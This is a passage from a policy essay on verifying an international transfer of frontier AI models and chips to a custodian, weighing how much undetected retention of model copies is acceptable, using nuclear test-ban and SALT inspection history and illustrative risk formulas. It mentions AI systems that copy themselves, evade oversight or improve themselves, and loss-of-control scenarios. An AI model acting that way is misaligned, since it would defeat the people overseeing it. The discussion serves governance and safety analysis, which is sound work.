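In a control transfer, the state with the best models would be in Baruch's position. It would want to see the custodian working, and its rivals' chips under control, before it gave anything up. The two sides could divide the chips into, say, ten batches and hand over each batch only after inspectors had confirmed the last. If either side then backed out, it would gain an advantage of at most one batch. This would not work for model weights, because part of a model is of little use to the custodian, and handing over a complete copy does not remove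 the original. Demanding control before surrender is therefore reasonable for chips, but it gives no assurance about a copy of the weights that the state has already hidden.

### Verification at gunpoint

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the proposed halt on superintelligence, is as strict as any of these critics, yet it expects inspectors to miss thousands of chips. The team imagines a scenario it calls "verification at gunpoint", in which leaders who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone give other governments an ultimatum. Those governments would have to prove to the leaders' satisfaction that they were not doing dangerous AI development, or the leaders would destroy their means of doing it. If the inspections proved too weak, governments would spend billions of dollars on better ones or demand more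 intrusive access.

The team can threaten force and still tolerate hidden chips because it requires every state to accept inspection but does not require inspectors to find every chip. The hidden chips only have to be too few for a serious superintelligence project.

The team also relies on controls over people and methods. It guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, progress in algorithms would slow to perhaps a third of its current rate. Watching 500 people is much easier than searching every building in a country. The United States and China could place auditors inside AI companies, much as the US government keeps two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Anyone who used more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train a model on monitored chips would have to submit the code, and inspectors would check that the code used only approved methods. The threat of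 force would deter states from exploiting any remaining gaps.

The limit on training would do little to stop a project with its own hidden chips. At the speed assumed earlier, even 10,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of the team's guess, would perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about 42 minutes. MIRI acknowledges this gap, so its plan depends heavily on restricting research. Restricting research would be harder if AI systems did it themselves. When the team wrote the essay, it believed that people were still driving progress but that this would probably change, and it gave that as a main reason to reach an agreement soon.

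MIRI's tolerance for hidden chips cannot be assumed to apply to a control transfer. Its proposed agreement would let people keep using today's models, so a copy of one would not be a violation. In a transfer, the custodian would be looking for a model that the transferring party was supposed to give up, and a model newer than today's might be able to do the research that MIRI wants to prevent.

One proposal is for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a secret project might have. Seeing how far it got would help a custodian judge how much it could safely miss. MIRI is undecided about this. The project would resemble the tests in which companies hire people to break into their own computers, but it could also lead the authorities to build the kind of AI they fear.

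As the Iraq war showed, an innocent state may never satisfy the ultimatum if its accusers decide what is sufficient only after the search. MIRI would permit force only when absolutely necessary, but the accusers would still judge when it is. The parties could reduce this danger by specifying in advance which inspections a state must pass and what result would clear it.

### Three inspections or seven

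The standard reply to the strict position is that certainty is impossible. DeSutter accepts this and says the question is whether verification is good enough given the risks. Someone then has to decide how much verification is enough, as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to do in their talks on a nuclear test ban.

Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious events. At first it asked to inspect every event that instruments could not identify. According to SIPRI, it later asked for a fraction of them, then 20 a year, then between 10 and 20, then eight and finally seven, with a secret fallback of six. The Soviet Union went from accepting none to accepting three. The United States insisted that the right number was a technical question. Daley agrees with the Soviet Union that it was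 a political one, since each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept.

In an invented example, instruments record 70 unidentified events in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have about a 20 percent chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and seven would have about a 42 percent chance. By Avenhaus's condition, three inspections would be enough if a state stood to lose about four times as much from exposure as it could gain from the tests, and seven would be enough if it stood to lose about 1.4 times as much. Better seismology could reduce the number of unidentified events or show inspectors where to look first, but it could not show how much the other government valued a secret test.

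A growing number of American experts thought that three inspections would deter cheating. The Soviets also offered to host unmanned seismic stations, but the United States did not accept. The two sides had not agreed on how inspections would work, so they were further apart than they seemed from the numbers alone.

They never closed the gap, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests, which both countries continued until the early 1990s. A total ban might have let a few small tests go undetected each year, but it could have prevented hundreds of others.

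A strict critic could reply that at least both countries were free to carry out those tests. Under a poorly verified ban, an honest country would have stopped while a dishonest one continued and perhaps gained an advantage. How far this justifies demanding seven inspections depends on how much a country could have learned from a few tests small enough to hide. Both arsenals were so large that it probably could not have learned enough to change the military balance.

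### What inspectors learn besides

Moscow resisted additional inspections partly because it feared espionage. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman treat this fear as a general obstacle to arms control. As Daley summarizes their argument, states need enough access to judge whether a rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if one side needs no more access than the other can safely allow. Demanding near-certainty increases the access needed, and if that exceeds what the other side can allow, there will be no agreement and no inspections.

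Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955 had this problem. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's reconnaissance aircraft fly freely over their territory and exchange blueprints of their military establishments. American leaders feared a surprise attack, and the flights could have eased that fear. But the United States also had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces first, and SIPRI notes that its main obstacle was not knowing exactly where to aim them. The same photographs could have provided that information, so the Soviets had good reason to refuse.

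Daley thinks AI makes the problem worse, because solving one part can aggravate another. Suppose inspectors read a data center's power records to check that nobody is running a retained model. Better AI tools would help them detect one, but might also let them work out when the host's military was using its own models. If the host withheld some records to prevent this, the inspectors would be less certain that no retained model was running. Opponents of the agreement in the inspectors' countries could then use that uncertainty to demand more access.

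Some forms of inspection could let a state keep its code, weights and training data secret. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that inspectors could rerun a sample of a data center's logged work on hardware that both sides trust, or compare its power use and network traffic with known patterns. But the *Summary* warns that indirect methods are hard to protect against a determined cheater, and that current chips may not withstand tampering by a government.

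Supporters of the strict standard can point to monitoring that was both rigorous and limited. Under START and the INF Treaty, American inspectors at the gates of a Russian missile plant in Votkinsk counted the missiles that came out. Smith reports that this and the matching arrangement in Utah cost the United States $12.4 million a year, and he criticizes New START for dropping it. Inspectors could count new chips at factory gates in much the same way, without learning what anyone later did with them. They would still have to find the chips already sold, which would require entering more sensitive places.

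### Strictness as a pretext

Some people ask for strict verification because they do not want an agreement. The Reagan administration said that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but SIPRI cites one analysis that found many of the administration's officials opposed any ban. Influential scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories fought a nuclear test ban for decades and encouraged their colleagues to think of ways to evade one. When a scientist at the Livermore laboratory later argued against a test ban to other scientists, he did not mention verification.

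However, a bad motive does not make an argument wrong. In the laboratories' best-known scenario, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Anyone who wanted a reliable ban had to deal with that possibility.

It is more useful to ask critics what would satisfy them. Smith gives a detailed list, including fixed warhead counts for each type of missile, unencrypted data from missile tests, and a return to monitoring at the factory gates. The United States and the Soviet Union had already accepted these measures in START, so his demands could be met. Garn's position is less clear. He said he favored arms limitation and offered to help restore the lost monitoring capability. But he also objected that SALT II would let the Soviets keep 308 of their heaviest missiles while the United States could have none, and better verification would not have changed that.

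Wallop named no verification measures that would have satisfied him. In the article that Clark sent to the White House, Wallop argued that weapons are dangerous because of the intentions of the people who hold them, and that enemies without weapons would fight hand to hand. Even so, he identified a real weakness in the SALT agreements. They limited launchers, which satellites could count, rather than production and research, which mattered more. Satellites could not count every launcher either, since a crew could launch an American Minuteman missile with equipment carried on the back of a jeep. A custodian could make the same mistake by concentrating on large data centers because they are easy to count, while a retained model ran in a small one.

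## Why would others accept more residual risk?

The main argument for tolerating some undetected cheating is that an imperfect agreement should be compared with what would happen without one. Harold Brown made this point, partly joking, when a senator asked how Mrs. Brown would like an "adequately faithful" husband. He answered that it would depend on the alternative. Without a control transfer, several states and companies would keep their frontier models, go on improving them and let no outsider inspect them. People who would accept more residual risk ask whether a transfer would be safer than that, even if someone might have kept a copy.

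Brown gave his answer in July 1979, at the Senate hearings on SALT II. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that verification experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied something nobody could attain. They spoke of adequacy instead, with five levels of confidence from "very low" to "high".

Krass wrote in SIPRI's concluding chapter that ease of verification is only one measure of a treaty's value. A treaty made up entirely of provisions that are easy to check, as he thought SALT was, might do nothing to slow the arms race. He preferred a treaty that achieved more, even if some of it was harder to check. But he warned that poorly verified provisions leave a treaty very vulnerable when the political mood changes.

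### Pacts between rivals that do not trust each other

Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies similar reasoning to a slowdown in AI development. Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. If American labs slowed down and China did not, the United States could lose a strategic advantage. If China restrained its own developers but believed that American labs were advancing in secret, it would have a strong reason to lift those restraints. Each side will therefore hold back only if it is confident enough that the other is doing the same.

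Wagman thinks the two countries can reach that point if they agree only on preventing catastrophe, even if they still disagree about privacy, censorship or the military use of AI. Neither would benefit from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or enable a biological attack. The pact would list warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself, or a sudden jump in chip use. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

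Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The goal is to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that compliance is the rational choice. This is the deterrence condition from inspection theory, stated without the math, and it may require far less than a 99 percent chance of detection.

Under the pact, however, each side would keep its own models and chips. If one side cheated during a pause, the other would fall behind but could resume work. A state that had given its models to a custodian could not recover so easily. Wagman's standard is therefore easier to defend for a pause than for a control transfer.

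In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) set a more modest aim for the talks the two governments were about to resume. Each side should learn enough about what the other fears from AI, and what it is doing about those fears, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration. If Thorbecke is right, weak verification could make both countries safer by slowing the race, even if it never caught a cheater.

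Shih and colleagues, in the Safe AI Forum's November paper, argue that verification could make more US-China cooperation possible by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. They discuss three complementary ways to check concrete claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

Concrete claims could also help parties decide how much risk to accept. A state cannot prove that it kept no copy of a model, but it might be able to show that a particular data center ran only approved models in March. Many such claims together would still leave gaps, but the parties would know where the gaps were and could estimate how much harm someone could do through them.

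### The comparison with no transfer

The closest precedent for this comparison comes from the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The United States signed it in 1996, but the Senate declined to ratify it in 1999 (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019). Opponents had argued that other countries could test in secret. In 2002 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined what such tests could achieve.

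The National Academies' *Potential Impact of Foreign Testing* compared secret testing under the treaty with strict observance by every country and with having no treaty at all. Strict observance would still leave some danger, since countries can build bombs without test explosions, as the United States did with the Hiroshima bomb and South Africa did with all six of its bombs. But without a treaty, India and Pakistan could test openly until they had perfected thermonuclear weapons. If the wider system against proliferation then broke down, Japan, South Korea and many others might follow.

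Physics Today's *NAS Finds No Flaws in Nuclear Treaty* reports the committee's conclusion that the worst case without a treaty "poses far bigger threats to US security interests" than the worst case of secret testing under one. A cheater could hide only small explosions, while a country outside the treaty could test whatever it liked. The treaty also gave its members an international monitoring network and a right to on-site inspection.

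Part of this reasoning applies to a retained model. Without a transfer, the state that might hide a copy would have the same model openly, with far more chips and complete freedom to improve it. A transfer would also give inspectors access they do not have now. But a hidden model can be as capable as the one the state surrendered, whereas a hidden nuclear test has to be small. And if the other parties have given up their own models, a single hidden copy could create a new imbalance.

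A simple formula shows when the transfer is still worth making. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the chance of catastrophe without a transfer and *q*<sub>1</sub> the chance with an honest one. Let *h* be the amount that an undetected retained model adds to that chance, and *r* the probability that there is such a model. The transfer reduces the overall danger if

*q*<sub>1</sub> + *rh* < *q*<sub>0</sub>, which means *r* < (*q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / *h*.

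Suppose catastrophe is 20 percent likely without a transfer and 5 percent likely with an honest one, and a retained model adds 50 percentage points to the risk. The transfer is then worth making as long as the chance of undetected retention is below 30 percent. The total risk is 15 percent if that chance is 20 percent, but it rises to 25 percent if the chance is 40 percent, and the parties would then be safer without the transfer. These numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrative.

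| Catastrophe without a transfer | With an honest transfer | Added by a retained model | Highest acceptable chance of undetected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 50 points | 30% |
| 20% | 5% | 95 points (always fatal) | 16% |
| 20% | 15% | 50 points | 10% |
| 1% | 0% | 100 points (always fatal) | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 10 points | No limit |

In the fourth row, an honest transfer gains only one point and a retained model always causes a catastrophe, so the parties can accept no more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. In the last row, the transfer would be worth making even if everyone knew the state had kept a copy, because the copy adds less danger than the transfer removes.

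This is the same calculation that led to near-certainty in the strict argument, where the acceptable chance of missing a model was the benefit of the agreement divided by the loss from a missed model. So the two camps could agree on the formula and still disagree about the transfer. People who think the present race is fairly safe will put the benefit low and demand a thorough search, while those who think it will probably end badly can accept a much weaker one.

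With a limit of 30 percent and an initial suspicion of 50 percent, a search that finds nothing is good enough if its detection probability is at least 57 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, the detection probability would have to be 99 percent. An initial suspicion of 20 percent is below the 30 percent limit before anyone searches. That would not justify skipping the search, since a state that expected no inspection would be more likely to keep a copy.

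The parties may also be able to wait for better inspection tools. Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of undetected retention from 20 to 10 percent. In the first example, that would lower the risk by five percentage points. If the danger that an honest transfer prevents would build up evenly over ten years, the delay would add only 1.5 points of risk, so it would be better to wait. If all of that danger would come within two years, the delay would add 7.5 points, and the parties should go ahead now. They should also consider that a cheater could use the extra year to hide copies.

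### Guesswork, unequal losses and complacency

Nobody knows the chance of catastrophe with or without a transfer. Krass raised the same problem with calculations that weighed a treaty's risks against its benefits. Analysts could estimate some of the risks, but they had no way to measure most of the benefit, which lay in reducing international tension and the chance of war. The day after publishing *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project also acknowledged great uncertainty about the future of AI and which strategy would be best.

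Guesses are also easy to manipulate. SIPRI describes how Henry Kissinger pressed intelligence analysts during SALT I for figures that would help him in the negotiations. A former member of his staff, whose job was to project Soviet submarine production, recalled having to make sure the Soviet proposals fell in the middle of the range. A government that wanted a control transfer could similarly choose a high estimate of the danger of going without one.

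A government that refuses to estimate these risks and insists on near-certainty is still guessing that the alternative is tolerable. The parties can try a range of figures. If an honest transfer removes between 5 and 20 percentage points of risk and a retained model adds between 25 and 95, the highest acceptable chance of undetected retention is between about 5 and 80 percent. If inspectors can bring that chance below 5 percent, the transfer is worth making under any of these assumptions. If they can only bring it down to 50 percent, whether to make the transfer depends on whose estimates are right.

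Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests writing detailed scenarios for competing plans, because a plan nobody has worked through step by step is more likely to have hidden flaws. Also writing a scenario for a world without a transfer would make the comparison fairer, though it would not supply the missing probabilities.

A second objection is that the state with the best models may lose more than the world gains. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank that published Smith's paper, argues that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI, and that regulation would probably disadvantage the United States more than other countries. It adds that China has often taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing them.

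Suppose the leading state would accept 10 more points of catastrophe risk to keep its lead. In the first example, a transfer is then worth only 5 points to it instead of 15, and it can accept at most a 10 percent chance of undetected retention by others, down from 30 percent. If it values its lead at 15 points or more, no amount of verification would make the transfer worthwhile. A rival that expects to gain 5 points from the leader's loss could accept a 40 percent chance.

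The nuclear test ban would have helped to preserve the American advantage, whereas a transfer of AI control would take the leader's advantage away. By the committee's count, the United States had conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China, so other countries had more to learn from further testing.

The other parties could compensate the leader, for example with guaranteed access to the custodian's models, a larger share of the income from them or more votes on how to use them. But the leader would still have to trust the custodian to keep these promises. Harack and colleagues find that agreements to transfer AI resources depend mainly on whether the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them. They consider pooled resources much easier to verify, which gives the leader a reason to insist on joint control.

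China has fears too. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. The same agreement cannot leave each country behind the other, so negotiators may be able to show at least one of them that it has exaggerated its relative loss. China's record on trade agreements is a reason to start with more suspicion and to demand better inspection and enforcement, but it does not make the alternative any safer.

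These replies may not be enough, because a transfer that makes the world safer on average can still be a bad deal for the state whose consent matters most, and the formula gives that state no reason to sign.

A transfer might also create a false sense of safety. Krass warned that too much emphasis on building confidence can make governments complacent and tempt others to exploit the treaty's loose provisions. Suppose governments in the first example felt safer and so stopped protecting their networks and studying the dangers of AI. If this raised the risk under an honest transfer from 5 to 10 percent, and the danger added by a retained model from 50 to 75 percentage points, the limit would fall from 30 to about 13 percent.

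Complacency is not inevitable, though. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and a 2012 update by the National Academy of Sciences found that the country was better able than ever to maintain its arsenal without tests and to detect secret tests by others. But the United States never ratified the test ban, so it may have stayed vigilant partly because it had no treaty in force to rely on. An agreement on AI could require its members to keep funding defenses and intelligence, and the custodian could publish its estimate of the chance that it had missed something.

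### Making a miss survivable

The parties can also accept a higher chance of undetected retention if they make a hidden copy less dangerous. In the first example, reducing the danger it adds from 50 to 25 points would double the acceptable chance from 30 to 60 percent.

The most direct way is to monitor chips so closely that weights alone are of little use. Harack and colleagues point out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Someone who kept a model but could find just a few dozen unmonitored chips could run only a handful of copies. That might be enough for espionage or early research, but probably not for a project that could overtake the custodian.

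However, the tools for monitoring what chips do are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that governments that agreed to pause training now would probably have to switch off their data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen. Scher and colleagues want their proposed halt to preserve access to current AI applications, but until then businesses and hospitals might have to do without some of these applications. Losing them would give governments a reason to leave the agreement.

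Strict control of chips also concentrates power. If the custodian could switch off any large data center, so could a government, hacker or AI system that took over the custodian's controls, unless several parties had to approve each shutdown.

The custodian can also survive a miss by keeping its lead. If its models stay well ahead of any retained copy, it can use them to find weaknesses in its members' networks before a cheater does. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project with a tenth of a leading lab's chips needs six times as long to make the same progress. If that is right, the custodian could stay ahead by improving its models at only about a sixth of the speed of an unrestricted lab.

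Keeping a lead for safety still continues the race. The custodian cannot see its hidden rival, so it may assume the worst and move faster than necessary. Each new model brings another chance of losing control. Suppose this research raised the risk under an honest transfer from 5 to 15 percent. To keep the limit at 30 percent, the lead would have to cut the danger added by a retained model from 50 percentage points to less than 17. It might not, especially since spies could steal the custodian's new methods for the hidden project.

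Other states might also fear the custodian. A body that permanently held the world's best models could dominate its own members, and worried members would have more reason to keep a copy as insurance. Outsiders might start competing projects. The custodian could reassure them by sharing its models and research, but it would then lose some of the lead meant to protect everyone.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full version of *Plan A*, takes almost the opposite approach. In its scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend this as "the least bad plan we currently know of" but do not present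 it as a prediction. In an earlier scenario, they predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

With many capable companies, one retained model would give its holder less of an advantage, and no single custodian would dominate. But public research would also help a hidden project, and the threat to destroy chips works best against chips that everyone can find. A state that had handed its declared chips to a custodian would have less to lose from such a threat.

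A supervised "shadow" project could show how dangerous a hidden one would be. If its team started from the surrendered model and made no progress in two years, the other parties could worry less about small hidden clusters. If the team advanced quickly, the other parties would know they had to search harder or tighten the limits on chips.

One failed attempt would be weak evidence of safety. If a hidden project had a 20 percent chance of success, a single supervised team of equal ability would fail four times out of five, and three independent teams would all fail about half the time. A real cheater might also have better researchers, or take risks that the custodian would forbid. For the test to be informative, its team would need considerable freedom, which would make the team harder to supervise.

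The custodian could tell the team to stop before its model became dangerous and estimate the remaining steps from the results so far. This would be safer, but the estimate would be least reliable if progress suddenly accelerated once the model could improve itself. If the team did not stop in time, it might build the system that the transfer was meant to prevent. Even a test that ended safely could produce a method for building a dangerous model with few chips. The custodian would have to keep that method secret from everyone, including the kind of cheater the test was meant to imitate.
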